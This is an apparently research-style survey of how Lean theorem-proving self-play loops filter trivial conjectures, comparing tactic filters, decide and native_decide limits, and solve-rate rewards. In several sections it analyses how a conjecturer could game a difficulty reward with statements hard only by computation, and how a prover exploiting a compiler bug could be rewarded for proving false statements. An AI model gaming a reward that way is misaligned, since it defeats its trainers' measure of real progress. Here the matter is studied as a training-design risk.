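Unfolding definitions alone should cause few wrong rejections, since it mostly exposes statements that were already easy. Wrong rejections become more likely when the designer also supplies lemma names. Onda and colleagues single out the theorem that the closure of a pre-open set is semi-open as an interesting connection, though straightforward to prove. The published proof calls `simp_all` with both definitions and three lemmas, then `tauto`, so a filter with the same names would discard the theorem.

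Library search with `exact?` catches renamed copies and many statements that follow from a single library lemma. It also rejects hard theorems that are already in the library. That is correct when searching for new results, but a training loop may lose useful practice if its prover doesn't yet know the library well.

A designer can add short chains of tactics that split a conjunction or start an induction, then try the usual tactics on each part. Splitting a conjunction is fairly safe, because the filter rejects the statement only if every part is easy. Induction is riskier, because a chain strong enough to prove the formula for the sum of odd numbers will also reject many other theorems whose only idea is the induction, and Hipster was built to keep those. Induction can also be slow. Trying six finishing tactics for each of three variables makes 18 chains, which at ten seconds each can take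 180 seconds, more than twice the maximum for Porto's whole test.

The filter can test a statement with hypotheses removed. If a tactic proves this stronger version, the original is true as well. Removing each of h hypotheses in turn multiplies the number of runs by h + 1, counting the run on the original, and removing every subset multiplies it by 2^h. The additional statements rejected this way are easy to prove in a stronger form, so few of these rejections should be mistakes.

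**Several formalizations.** The filter can test different versions of a conjecture and combine the verdicts. Suppose the filter misses an easy statement 40% of the time and wrongly rejects a good one 5% of the time, and that its mistakes on three versions are independent. These rates are invented to show the trade-off:

| Rule for three versions | Easy statements missed | Good statements rejected |
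|---|---|---|
| Reject if any version is closed | 6% | 14% |
| Reject if at least two are closed | 35% | 0.7% |
| Reject only if all are closed | 78% | 0.01% |

Real mistakes would be correlated, which would make the differences smaller. Obtaining versions that mean the same thing is also a problem. Porto checked seven formalizations that compiled and found that three weren't faithful to the original. One stated only one direction of an equivalence, and another made the central event trivial. If a tactic closes such a version, the filter rejects a good conjecture because of a bad translation. Requiring a Lean proof that the versions are equivalent would prevent this, but that proof may be hard to find.

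For theorems like Wilson's, the designer can run `simp?`, which reports the rules that `simp` used. If a single tagged lemma states the whole conjecture, the filter can label the conjecture "known" instead of "trivial". This doesn't reject any more conjectures and is more precise than a list of forbidden words, but it doesn't work for `norm_num`'s irrationality proofs, which use a procedure rather than a lemma about √2.

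## How do statements that are hard only by computation get through?

For any natural number k, the number k² + k is even. A conjecturer can turn this one fact into as many statements as it likes by choosing a bound:

```lean
example : ∀ k < 150000, Even (k ^ 2 + k) := by decide
```

`decide` checks such a statement case by case, for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 149,999. A short argument covers every bound at once. Since k² + k = k(k + 1), it is a product of two consecutive numbers, and one of them must be even:

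```lean
example (n : ℕ) : ∀ k < n, Even (k ^ 2 + k) := by
  intro k _
  rw [show k ^ 2 + k = k * (k + 1) by ring]
  exact Nat.even_mul_succ_self k
```

Suppose each case takes one millisecond and time is the only limit on `decide`. A filter that gives `decide` ten seconds then catches the statement for bounds up to 10,000. If the verifier timeout (the longest Lean may spend checking one of the prover's proofs) is 200 seconds, the prover can use `decide` to prove the statement for bounds up to 200,000. The 190,000 statements in between pass the filter as non-trivial, but the prover can prove each of them with `decide` alone and no new idea. Both limits are realistic, though they come from different systems: Porto's test gives `decide` ten seconds, and Dong and Ma allow 200 seconds for each Lean proof.

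In general, if a case takes c seconds, the filter allows b seconds and the verifier allows V, the gap is

b/c < n ≤ V/c

A faster computer raises both ends but leaves their ratio, V/b, at 20. The gap is narrower when the number of cases grows faster than n:

| Statement | Cases | Largest n caught in 10 s | Largest n provable in 200 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| k² + k is even for all k < n | n | 10,000 | 200,000 |
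| jk(j + k) is even for all j, k < n | n² | 100 | 447 |
| If n + 1 objects go into n boxes, two share a box | nⁿ⁺¹ | 4 | 5 |

In the last row, `decide` would try every way of placing the objects. Only the statement about six objects and five boxes falls in the gap.

### Finding a proof and checking it

*Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty* (Dean and Naibo, 2024) uses the term "discovermental complexity" for the difficulty of finding a proof. This difficulty is close to zero for the statement about k² + k, because a prover can write `decide` without looking at the mathematics. Nearly all the computation goes into checking the proof. A prover that trains on such statements learns when to write `decide`, and it probably learns little from the thousandth example that it didn't learn from the first few.

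Dean and Naibo examine three open problems that computers helped to resolve. They argue that the methods were refined versions of brute force, generating candidates and testing them, which can settle only statements of low logical complexity. Such methods can easily settle a statement about all k below 150,000 with 150,000 checks. Without the bound, `decide` can't prove the statement however much computation it is given, and the prover needs an argument such as the factorization into k(k + 1).

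### What stops `decide` on large instances

`decide` is limited by recursion depth as well as time. To check a claim about all k below n, Lean's standard procedure first checks it for all k below n − 1 and then checks the last case. It handles n − 1 the same way, so up to n steps can be unfinished at once.

This can exhaust the stack, the memory that holds unfinished steps. In *Native decide performance on bounded forall problems*, Clune (2025) tested the compiled version of `decide` on a simple statement about shifting binary numbers. It was slow with a bound of 2¹⁵ (32,768) and overflowed the stack at 2²⁰ (about a million). An ordinary loop over the same million numbers finished very quickly, as did a tactic that Clune wrote to go through them in a different way. This suggests that the standard procedure was at fault, not the arithmetic. Plain `decide` also has to stay within Lean's recursion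 limit, `maxRecDepth`, and at the default setting it would probably fail well before n = 10,000.

Memory was the obstacle in a much larger calculation. A number is powerful if every prime that divides it does so at least twice, as with 8 = 2³ and 9 = 3². Erdős conjectured that three consecutive numbers are never all powerful. Mian and Siddique (2026), in *A Kernel-Certified Verification of the Erdős–Mollin–Walsh Conjecture below 10^14*, proved in Lean that no such triple exists below 10¹⁴. When they put the whole search into one call to `decide`, it took 12.6 seconds for numbers up to 10⁸. At 10⁹ it never finished, because the kernel keeps the whole web of intermediate expressions in memory, and this had grown past 1.7 gigabytes. They got around the problem by splitting the search below 10¹⁴ into 3,204 checks, each in its own process. (The 12.6-second call falls in the gap described above,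 since it is too slow for a ten-second filter and easily fast enough for a 200-second verifier.)

Mian and Siddique's measurements also show that the time per case is not constant. In an earlier search up to 10¹², the first of 320 checks took 3.8 seconds and the last took between 242 and 305 seconds, although each covered about 2,500 numbers. Most of the time went into tests that every check repeated on large numbers. After Mian and Siddique computed the shared results once and stored them in a table, the 320 checks ran 23.8 times as fast.

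Some functions stop `decide` no matter how few cases there are to check. One is Mathlib's integer square root, `Nat.sqrt`, which uses well-founded recursion. Mian and Siddique wrote their own version with an explicit step counter, and 64 steps are enough for any number below 2⁶⁴. According to the Lean Language Reference, evaluation can also get stuck if a library author built the decision program with tactics such as `rw` or `simp`. A statement with only ten cases may therefore pass a filter that relies on `decide` if it uses such a function.

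A gap between filter and prover appears when time is the limit that matters, or when the prover can raise the recursion and memory limits and the filter doesn't. A proof can raise them by setting an option. Mian and Siddique, for instance, had to raise Lean's default heartbeat limit to check their table. Recursion and memory limits don't create a gap if they are the same for both. If recursion stops `decide` at n = 5,000 for both, ten seconds is enough for the filter to catch everything the prover could prove with that tactic.

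### A large prime needs calculation in any case

The statement about k² + k has a proof that avoids the calculation, but a better proof that a particular large number is prime only makes the calculation much shorter.

`norm_num` proves that a number p is prime by trial division, trying possible divisors up to √p. According to Mathlib's documentation, this causes trouble above 25 bits because the proof becomes an expression thousands of levels deep, and the kernel seems to overflow its stack when checking it. That depth is expected, since the square root of 2²⁵ is about 5,800 and half of the numbers below that are odd.

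The warning may describe an older version, because larger proofs have worked. In *The Set of Primes Is Supernatural*, Mayeux (2026) formalized a paper with tables of large primes, including 2⁶⁴ + 93. Trial division for this number takes about 2³¹ steps, and Mayeux reports that the heaviest primality proofs together used to take about an hour. A filter with a ten-second budget won't find such a proof, even if the kernel can finish it.

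Mayeux replaced these proofs with Lucas certificates. To show that p is prime, a certificate gives a number a such that

aᵖ⁻¹ leaves remainder 1 on division by p, and

a⁽ᵖ⁻¹⁾/q does not, for any prime q that divides p − 1.

(In the second line, the whole exponent is (p − 1)/q.) For p = 7, a = 3 works because 3⁶ = 729 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 7, while 3³ leaves 6 and 3² leaves 2. Under these conditions, the powers of a have p − 1 different remainders modulo p, all invertible. Every nonzero remainder is therefore invertible, which happens only when p is prime.

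For p = 2⁶⁴ + 93,

p − 1 = 2² × 3² × 29 × 38,652,541 × 457,131,527

With five different primes here, the certificate needs six powers of a. Repeated squaring computes each power with at most about 130 multiplications, so all six take fewer than 800, compared with two billion trial divisions. The two large factors also need their own certificates, which add a little work.

A prover learns a new method when it writes its first Lucas primality certificate. After that, proving more numbers prime mostly tests whether it can factor p − 1 and find a suitable base a, which Mayeux left to an external program. The proof doesn't rely on that program being correct, because Lean checks the factorization and the powers of a.

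### `native_decide` trusts the compiler

`native_decide`, also written `decide +native`, runs the decision program as compiled code instead of evaluating it in the kernel. If the program returns `true`, the tactic adds that result as an axiom, so the kernel accepts the proof without repeating the calculation.

A proof by `native_decide` depends on the compiler and on library annotations that replace a definition with faster code. According to the Lean Language Reference, the tactic can prove a false statement if the fast code gives a different answer from the definition. Mathlib doesn't allow `native_decide` (Moreira-Rosa, 2025, *About native_decide*).

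A training loop can detect these proofs with the command `#print axioms`, which lists the axioms a theorem depends on. Up to Lean 4.28, all native calculations appeared under one shared axiom, `Lean.trustCompiler`. *Heads up* (Breitner, February 2026) announced the current system, in which each calculation adds its own axiom, whose name shows which tactic added it. A loop that bans native evaluation can reject any proof that depends on an axiom with `_native` in its name.

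There is less reason to ban `native_decide` from the filter than from the prover. If a compiler bug makes the filter wrongly reject a statement, the loop loses one conjecture, but if the prover exploits the same bug, the loop rewards a proof of a false statement and training makes similar proofs more likely. A designer can therefore let the filter use `native_decide` while forbidding it to the prover.

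The gap is much wider if the prover may use `native_decide` and the filter uses only `decide`. Suppose compiled code takes a microsecond per case instead of a millisecond. The filter still stops at 10,000 cases, but the prover could check 200 million in 200 seconds. With the standard procedure, a stack overflow like Clune's would probably stop the prover before a million cases, which still leaves a large gap.

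### Some finite calculations matter

A filter that rejected every statement a finite calculation could settle would discard Mian and Siddique's theorem. Like the statement about k² + k, the theorem has the outward form "for every n up to a bound, something holds."

Their proof uses mathematics to reduce the number of cases to check. At a millisecond per case, checking 10¹⁴ numbers one at a time would take more than 3,000 years, while their checks took about 30 hours of processor time. An even number that isn't divisible by 4 can't be powerful, because 2 divides it only once. If a triple started with an even number n, either n or n + 2 would be of this kind, so n must be odd. It is therefore enough to look for odd powerful numbers that differ by 2. Every odd powerful number has the form a²b³, so these numbers can be listed directly. Only seven pairs below 10¹⁴ differ by 2, and in each pair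 the number in between isn't powerful. For the first pair, 25 and 27, that number is 26 = 2 × 13.

Other programs had already searched much further, up to 10²², but the new theorem doesn't require anyone to trust the program that did the searching.

In other cases a finite calculation completes a general theorem. Hellwig (2026), in *Resolvent Components of Completely Normal Elements and the Morgan-Mullen Conjecture*, proved a 1996 conjecture that every extension of finite fields contains an element with two special properties. A general argument handles all but 70 of the remaining cases, and Hellwig found suitable elements for those 70 by computer. The Lean version runs its large calculations outside the kernel, so it relies on Lean's compiler and interpreter.

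Neither theorem would be directly useful in a training loop with a 200-second timeout, since a prover couldn't finish the calculations in time. But some of the steps would make good exercises, such as the lemma that a number that leaves remainder 2 when divided by 4 is never powerful. `decide` can't prove that lemma because it puts no bound on the number.

### Matching the filter to the prover

The most direct way to close the gap is to give each tactic in the filter at least as much time as the verifier timeout. If the filter and the prover also have the same tactics, options, memory and hardware, then any statement the prover can close with a single listed tactic is one that the filter would have caught. (The exception is a proof that takes almost exactly the time allowed, which may succeed on one run and fail on the next.)

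Giving each of Porto's six tactics 200 seconds raises the maximum time per statement from 80 seconds to 1,200. For the 3.6 million conjectures in Dong and Ma's Lean run, that could take 1.2 million core-hours. Giving the 200 seconds only to `decide` and `norm_num`, the two tactics most likely to succeed just by calculating for longer, cuts the maximum to 460 seconds. Shortening the verifier timeout to ten seconds would also close the gap, but the loop would lose any proof that legitimately needs longer.

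Filtering after the prover has run, by looking at its proofs, takes less compute. If Lean accepts a proof that consists only of `decide`, the filter should reject the statement, however long the check took.

A filter given as much time as the prover can still let through statements that are hard only by computation if the prover has stronger tools. Dong and Ma let their Lean prover use every tactic, including `decide +kernel` and `native_decide`. A filter for such a prover should also try these variants, with the recursion and heartbeat limits set as high as the prover is allowed to set them.

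The alternative is to restrict the prover. In their Isabelle experiments, Dong and Ma rejected any proof that contained the name of one of five processor-intensive tactics. Bailey and colleagues gave no reward to Lean proofs that used `try`, because it often caught their prover in infinite loops. Banning `decide` in this way would be a mistake, since it is useful for small steps inside longer proofs. Mayeux's certificates use it, for example. A ban also wouldn't stop the calculation, because `rfl` can often replace `decide` when the goal is an equation.

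### Limiting or shrinking the numbers

A limit on the size of numerals is easy to add but also easy to avoid. Suppose the filter rejects any statement containing a numeral above 10,000. It would reject the example with 150,000 but accept the same statement with the bound written as `15 * 10^4`. Mayeux's file writes the prime 2⁶⁴ + 93 as

```lean
(2:ℕ) ^ (2 ^ 6) + 2 * 46 + 1
```

in which the largest numeral is 46. A filter could work out the value of each expression first, but nested quantifiers would still get past it. A claim about all pairs of numbers below 400 has 160,000 cases.

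Rerunning the filter on a smaller version of the statement is more promising. At the assumed speed, `decide` would need a tenth of a second for the claim about k² + k with 100 in place of 150,000. If `decide` proves the small version but times out on the original, the filter can flag the original as hard only because of its size.

The small version can mislead, though. Euler noticed that k² + k + 41 is prime for every k from 0 to 39. It isn't prime for k = 40, where it equals 41². Consider two statements with a bound of one million:

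- k² + k + 41 is prime for every k below the bound. This is false, but it becomes true if the bound shrinks to 30. The test would flag it, which does no harm because the statement is useless for training anyway.
- k² + k + 41 is composite for some k below the bound. This is true, but it becomes false with a bound of 30, so the test would miss it.

Shrinking the numbers in a statement can also empty a range. A claim about all k between 1,000 and 150,000 becomes vacuous if the upper bound drops to 100, so the test should shorten the range, not just reduce the largest number. The most serious mistake is to flag a result like Mian and Siddique's, whose small version is easy to check, which is a reason to label flagged statements instead of deleting them.

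A designer can also replace the numeral with a variable. If a tactic proves that, for every n, k² + k is even for all k below n, the version with n = 150,000 follows, and the filter can reject it. If no tactic proves the general version, it may make a better exercise than the original, because the prover can't rely on checking cases. The general version may be false, as it is for Euler's formula, so the designer should treat it as a new conjecture.

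### STP's penalty for slow proofs

Dong and Ma's system, STP, discourages slow proofs through training. It multiplies the training weight of each correct Lean proof by

βᵀ, where β = e^(−0.01)

and T is the time that Lean took to check the proof. If T is in seconds, the factor is 0.98 for a two-second proof, 0.90 for ten seconds and 0.14 for 200 seconds. A two-second proof therefore counts about seven times as much as a 200-second one.

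The penalty was meant to save checking time. It is less suited to keeping computational statements out, because it applies only to the prover's training examples. The conjecturer learns from conjectures that the prover solves in at least one attempt but no more than a quarter of them, however long the proofs take. The penalty could even let more computational statements through. If it makes the prover less likely to write slow `decide` proofs, the solve rate on statements that need them will fall, possibly from above a quarter into the range that STP selects.

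Two other rules in STP probably do more to exclude these statements. Most of the conjecturer's prompts name a lemma, and STP selects a conjecture only if its proof uses that lemma, which a proof consisting only of `decide` normally wouldn't do. (Some prompts contain only a trivial lemma, and the rule presumably has no effect on those.) STP also divides the length of each conjecture's shortest proof by the length of the conjecture, and drops the 20% with the lowest ratios. A conjecture with a one-word proof should rank near the bottom, but because this rule always removes the same share, some would survive if more than a fifth of the candidates had one-word proofs. Dong and Ma don't report separate tests of these rules or of the time penalty, so their effect on computational statements is unknown.

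### Is there evidence that conjecturers drift this way?

Judging from how filters and rewards work, a Lean conjecturer could move toward statements that need heavier computation, but no published experiment appears to have measured this.

The inference also requires some of the prover's attempts to fail, in addition to a gap in the filter. If the prover writes `decide` in every attempt and has enough time, its solve rate is 1, so a difficulty reward of one minus the solve rate is 0. Some attempts could fail because the prover sometimes tries a cleverer proof and gets it wrong, or because the calculation takes almost exactly as long as the verifier allows. In the second case, if small differences in machine load let only one attempt in eight finish, the conjecturer gets a reward of 7/8, the highest possible with eight attempts, just by choosing the right bound.

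The closest measured case in Lean is a different problem, in which the conjectures from one of Bailey and colleagues' runs became long and full of alternatives joined by "or". Outside theorem proving, at least one system is designed to guard against problems that are hard only by computation. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) trains a model to write optimization problems, and its reward favours constraints that interact and penalizes duplicated parts, so that the model doesn't gain by "merely increasing instance size". This reward gave better results than one based on the solve rate, but the comparison doesn't show how often a Lean conjecturer would make statements harder just by using larger numbers.

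A Lean loop could measure this with little extra work. It already checks every proof, so it could also record how long each check takes and whether the proof is a single call to `decide` or `norm_num`. If the checking times, the share of such proofs, and the bounds in the statements all rose from round to round, that would be direct evidence of the drift.

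## Is the filter still needed when the prover's solve rate is measured?

A training loop has to run its prover on new conjectures anyway, and the solve rate shows how easy each one is for that prover. A designer could therefore define "too easy" by the solve rate instead of a list of tactics. Dong and Ma do this, as do Bailey and colleagues, and neither team runs an automation filter.

### Cut-offs based on the solve rate

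STP, Dong and Ma's system, makes 32 attempts at each conjecture. Its conjecturer learns only from conjectures with a solve rate above 0 and no higher than 1/4, which means one to eight accepted proofs. The prover learns from its accepted proofs only if the solve rate is below 1/2. For the final retraining, which restarts from the original model, Dong and Ma lower that limit to 1/4 and keep at most 16 different proofs per statement.

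Bailey and colleagues instead compare the conjectures in a batch with one another and give no reward for the easiest 30%.

| System | Attempts | Conjectures that reward the conjecturer | Statements that train the prover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and Ma | 32 | solved in 1 to 8 attempts | solved in 1 to 15 attempts |
| Bailey and colleagues | 8 | solved at least once, and not among the easiest 30% | solved in 1 to 4 attempts |

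STP's limit is absolute, so a round of only easy conjectures gives its conjecturer no training examples. Under the 30% rule, a conjecture that the prover solves in six of eight attempts can still earn a reward of 1/4 if enough of the batch is easier. A conjecture that the prover solves every time earns nothing in either system.

Bailey and colleagues also used solve rates to choose their target theorems, but they measured them with provers other than the one they trained. They removed problems that STP's prover solved in more than four of eight attempts, and then any that a stronger model, Kimina-Prover-Preview, solved in more than two of eight. A few of the removed problems may still have been hard for the model they trained.

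Provers trained on fixed lists of problems use similar tests. *Seed-Prover* (2025) describes a Lean system that excludes problems with a solve rate above 1/4 from reinforcement learning. *BFS-Prover* (2025) uses a single deterministic search of the model's most probable tactics instead of repeated sampling. If the search finds a proof, the system leaves the statement out as too simple. This test can't distinguish a statement that the prover would solve in half its attempts from one that it would never solve.

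### Where the two tests disagree

| Kind of statement | Automation filter | Solve rate |
|---|---|---|
| A listed tactic closes it, and the prover usually writes that tactic | rejects it before any attempt | drops it after the attempts |
| A listed tactic closes it, but the prover rarely writes that tactic | rejects it | rewards it as hard |
| No listed tactic closes it, but the prover knows a routine proof | passes it | drops it |
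| It needs an idea that the prover finds only sometimes | usually passes it | rewards it |
| It is false | passes it | gives it no reward |

The solve rate is better than the filter at detecting routine proofs that take more than one tactic. None of Porto's six tactics proved the formula for the sum of the first n odd numbers, but a strong prover should find the three-line induction nearly every time. The solve rate also adjusts as the prover learns. Once a prover has learned to write `simp`, the statements that `simp` closes get solve rates near 1, without anyone having to add `simp` to a list of tactics.

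If the prover rarely writes the tactic that would work, a filter changes which statements earn a reward. For example, `norm_num` proves the irrationality of √7 in one step. A prover that has mostly seen the textbook argument might fail with that argument in seven of eight attempts and write `norm_num` in the other. The solve rate is then 1/8, which earns the highest possible difficulty reward.

Such statements probably exist, though nobody has measured how common they are. Sun and colleagues' prover seems to have missed several contest problems that a single tactic could prove, despite 32 attempts at each. Some provers also tend to write long proofs. According to *MPS-Prover*, proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2 were on average about 15 times as long as those of its own prover. Bailey and colleagues started training from the 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2. A long proof can go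 wrong in more places than a single tactic call, which would lower the solve rate on easy statements.

Their quality score offers some protection, because they instruct the scoring model to give trivial lemmas a low score. But the model has to judge whether a lemma is trivial by reading the statement, without running any tactics.

Training should also correct the problem over time. The prover trains on its one accepted `norm_num` proof, so it should write `norm_num` more often in later rounds, until such statements no longer earn a reward. But if it never writes `norm_num`, it has no accepted proof to learn from, and the statement looks the same as a false one.

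A filter also saves proof attempts, but a designer can save some of them without one. In STP, a conjecture can no longer be used to train either model once the prover has proved it 16 times, so the loop could stop attempting it then. This would halve the attempts at a statement that the prover always solves, without changing anything else. A riskier rule would stop if the first four attempts all succeed. It would lose a conjecture with a true solve rate of 1/4 only 0.4% of the time (0.25⁴) and would cut the attempts at an always-solved statement from 32 to four. In a loop that makes eight attempts per statement, the same rule would save only half of them. It also splits the work into two passes, which is awkward for loops that generate all their proofs in one large batch.

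*Survive or Collapse* (2026) gives a reason not to rely on the reward alone. It separates the gate, which decides which self-generated tasks enter training, from the reward, which updates the model on the admitted tasks. In its experiments, a strict gate kept self-play stable under every reward tested, and no reward was enough without the gate. These results have limited bearing on Lean filters because the gate did not test for triviality and one of the rewards was computed without access to correct answers, whereas Lean checks every proof. The solve-rate limits on the prover's training data are also a kind of gate, so the result doesn't show that a loop with such limits also needs a tactic filter.

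Neither test measures how useful a statement is, and statements with equal solve rates can differ in usefulness. *CompassPlay* estimates usefulness by checking whether training on a conjecture's proof would change the prover in the same direction as training on the seed's proof. Its reward combines this estimate with a factor that penalizes copies of the seed. With this reward, the prover solved as many Lean targets in 93 rounds as it did in 150 with a plain difficulty reward, and used 40% fewer GPU-hours. By round 150 the gap was small, at 2,031 targets against 2,010 out of 3,323, and each method had only one run.

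### Chance failures in eight attempts

With only eight attempts, the measured solve rate can be far from the true one. A statement with a true solve rate of 95% has about a one-in-three chance (1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.34) of failing at least once and so no longer counting as always solved. A difficulty reward limits the harm, because one failure in eight adds only 1/8 to the reward. In *CompassPlay*, the reward doesn't depend on the solve rate once a statement qualifies, so an easy statement that fails once by chance could receive as much reward as a hard one. Its Lean version reduces this risk by also excluding the easiest 30% of each batch.

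The 30% rule works well if easy statements are a minority, but it can't remove them all if they make up most of the batch. Bailey and colleagues also rescale the rewards in each batch to run from 0 to 1. If every statement in a batch had a true solve rate of 95% and the same quality score, the full reward would go to whichever statements the prover happened to fail on most often. An automation filter whose budget is set in steps avoids this problem because it returns the same result on every run.

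Noise also affects hard statements. For k attempts at a statement with true solve rate p, the average difficulty reward is

(1 − p) − (1 − p)ᵏ

The first term is the average of one minus the measured solve rate. The second term removes the cases where all k attempts fail, which earn 0 instead of 1. The table leaves out the 30% rule and the quality score.

| True solve rate | Average reward, 8 attempts | Average reward, 32 attempts |
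|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.13 | 0.46 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 0.87 |
| 25% | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.05 |

With eight attempts, the average reward peaks at a true solve rate of about 26%. It is lower for harder statements because the prover often fails all eight attempts. A statement that `norm_num` closes would therefore get the highest average reward if the prover wrote `norm_num` in about a quarter of its attempts.

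STP makes 32 attempts at each conjecture and uses a limit of 1/4, which makes errors much less likely. A conjecture with a true solve rate of 1/2 gets eight or fewer accepted proofs in 32 attempts only 0.35% of the time. With eight attempts, the same limit would let it through 14% of the time. The extra accuracy requires four times as many attempts at every conjecture.

### A training run that kept closable conjectures

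Onda and colleagues keep the conjectures that `aesop` proves. They trained DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B with GRPO on 192 conjectures about interiors and closures in topology, all generated from one seed file. To measure progress, they made 128 attempts at each conjecture, or 24,576 in total.

| Training | Accepted proofs | Conjectures solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,285 (9.3%) | 47 |
| 1 epoch | 2,306 (9.4%) | 48 |
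| 10 epochs | 3,657 (14.9%) | 49 |
| 34 epochs, with 121 conjectures added for the last 24 | 5,307 (21.6%) | 50 |

Over the first ten epochs, which took about 16 hours on a machine with eight GPUs, the number of accepted proofs rose by 60%, but the number of conjectures solved rose only from 47 to 49. Even if the prover proved both additional conjectures in all 128 attempts at each, they would account for only 256 of the 1,372 additional proofs. The prover mostly became more reliable on conjectures it could already prove.

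Chance alone could explain a change of two. If the prover's true solve rate on a conjecture is 1%, it fails all 128 attempts about 28% of the time, so the same model could solve that conjecture in one test and miss it in the next.

These figures come from the conjectures used for training. Onda and colleagues also tested the prover on 14 conjectures about alpha-open sets. It solved nine before training, eight after ten epochs and nine after 34. The number of accepted proofs out of 1,792 attempts went from 466 to 454 and then 536.

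The run doesn't isolate the effect of keeping closable conjectures. Onda and colleagues don't report how many of the 192 conjectures `aesop` can close, and they didn't do a comparison run without the closable ones. A proper test would train two copies of the prover with the same number of attempts, one on the original set and one on a set with the closable conjectures replaced by others, and compare both on unseen statements.

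### The case for keeping some easy statements

A prover has to learn the tactics, and a statement that `omega` closes is the simplest example of when to use `omega`. Easy statements like this may matter most early in training, when the prover fails at nearly everything else.

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) studied this situation outside mathematics in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*. They asked a model with 1.5 billion parameters to find the path from the centre of a star-shaped graph to a named endpoint, where the graph had ten branches of ten nodes each. The model never succeeded, and four reinforcement learning methods made no progress, including three designed to help when successes are rare. An ordinary method worked once half the training problems used smaller graphs, with five branches of five nodes each.

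Adding graphs that were easier still did not help. When the added graphs had only two branches, the model often explored two branches and then committed to an answer, which fails on a graph with ten. When the branches had only two nodes, the model learned to look the answer up in the list of connections. But training on all four kinds of graph together worked, so the very easy ones did no lasting harm when more useful ones were present. Prakash and Buvanesh recommend including every available level of difficulty, because it is hard to know in advance which will help.

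If the result carries over to Lean, which they leave open, statements that one tactic closes are probably like the graphs that need only a lookup. A filter could then remove those statements with little loss, as long as the conjecturer also produces statements of intermediate difficulty. The result may matter less for loops like that of Bailey and colleagues, whose prover had already been trained with large-scale reinforcement learning on Lean.

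Easy lemmas might also help with hard targets, which is why Bailey and colleagues' conjecturer writes one for each unsolved target. For the last 300 targets that their prover solved, the prover trained on the target's conjecture in a larger share of rounds as it got closer to a solution. We would expect this rise if the conjectures helped, but it could also happen if the prover was simply getting better at that kind of mathematics.

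*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger effect for AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's Lean prover. When a long search fails to solve a problem, AlphaProof generates many variants of it, including simplifications and generalizations, and trains on them. This raised the share of problems solved by 15 percentage points on each of two benchmarks, compared with a 12-hour search on one of Google's chips. Hubert and colleagues don't report how much of the gain came from very easy variants.

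*Seed-Prover* leaves out problems with solve rates above 1/4 and also generates easier variants of problems that are too hard for its prover. A lemma that is easier than an olympiad problem can still be much too hard for `simp`.

Some useful lemmas are trivial to prove. In the earlier proof that a square never leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3, the main step was to state that n leaves remainder 0, 1 or 2, which `omega` proves at once. The hard part is thinking of that statement. Proving it as a separate exercise teaches the prover to write `omega`, but not to introduce the three cases in a longer proof.

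### The case for leaving them out

*MPS-Prover* reports no loss of performance from dropping theorems with proofs of at most three steps, which is direct but limited evidence against keeping easy examples. Its explanation is that long proofs also end in easy steps. For a prover trained on one step at a time, each of these is a separate example, so it still gets plenty of practice with `simp_all` and `nlinarith`. A prover trained to write whole proofs gets these steps only within longer texts.

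The paper also reports that tactics such as `aesop` and `simp_all` appear so often in training data that models suggest them where they do nothing. The designers therefore removed about another 5% of the data, in which a tactic had left the goal unchanged. Statements that automation can prove could make this problem worse, especially in a prover that learns by imitating accepted proofs, because it would train on every easy proof. In a GRPO loop, statements that are always solved mostly waste compute instead.

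Many provers also learn the basic tactics before the loop starts. Dong and Ma first train on human-written proofs from Mathlib, many of them very short. Because STP's prover may forget some of these skills over many rounds, they periodically retrain it from the original model on a mixture that includes the Mathlib proofs. This training makes it less necessary for the conjecturer to supply easy exercises.

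### Different rules for the two models

A designer can use statements that automation closes to teach the prover without rewarding the conjecturer for writing them. When the filter rejects a statement because `norm_num` closes it, the filter has also found a proof that Lean accepts. The designer can add a limited number of these proofs for each tactic to the prover's fine-tuning data. The prover doesn't have to attempt the statements, and the method works even for a tactic that the prover never writes on its own. A GRPO loop normally learns only from the model's own attempts, so it would need a separate fine-tuning stage to use these proofs.

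The designer can also send a small random sample of the rejected statements to the prover without rewarding the conjecturer for them. A low solve rate on the sample would show that the prover can still learn from statements that automation proves, and that a loop relying on solve rates alone would reward the conjecturer for some of them. If the prover solves nearly all of the sample, the filter mainly saves compute, and sampling 5% of the rejected statements would keep 95% of that saving. No published Lean loop appears to have tried either approach.

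## How does filter strength change what the conjecturer learns to propose?

No published experiment appears to have trained conjecturers against automation filters of different strengths and compared what they then proposed. The closest evidence comes from loops that instead changed a rule about proof length, a quality score, a penalty for copying, or a test that rejects broken programs.

### A toy model

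This model is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. A conjecturer writes four kinds of statement, each with a fixed solve rate.

| Kind of statement | Starting share | Solve rate |
|---|---|---|
| One-tactic: an ordinary filter closes it | 50% | 0.9 |
| Wrapped: an equally easy fact in a form that only a stronger filter closes | 25% | 0.7 |
| Needlessly complex: hard to prove, but teaches nothing | 5% | 0.2 |
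| Useful | 20% | 0.4 |

Each round multiplies the share of each kind of statement by its reward, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%. A real conjecturer would behave this way if training made it imitate its own last batch exactly, with each statement weighted by its reward. A weak filter sets the reward to zero for one-tactic statements, and a strong filter sets it to zero for both one-tactic and wrapped statements.

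The model compares two rewards. A provability reward rises with the solve rate, and here it equals the solve rate. The difficulty reward is one minus the solve rate. With the difficulty reward and no filter, the first round gives

0.50 × 0.1 = 0.05, 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075, 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04 and 0.20 × 0.6 = 0.12

These add up to 0.285, so the share of useful statements rises from 20% to 0.12 / 0.285 = 42%. The next table shows that share over ten rounds.

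| Reward | Filter | Round 1 | Round 3 | Round 5 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provability | none | 11% | 3% | 0.6% | 0.01% |
| Provability | weak | 30% | 13% | 5% | 0.3% |
| Provability | strong | 89% | 97% | 99% | almost 100% |
| Difficulty | none | 42% | 57% | 48% | 18% |
| Difficulty | weak | 51% | 57% | 48% | 18% |
| Difficulty | strong | 75% | 63% | 49% | 18% |

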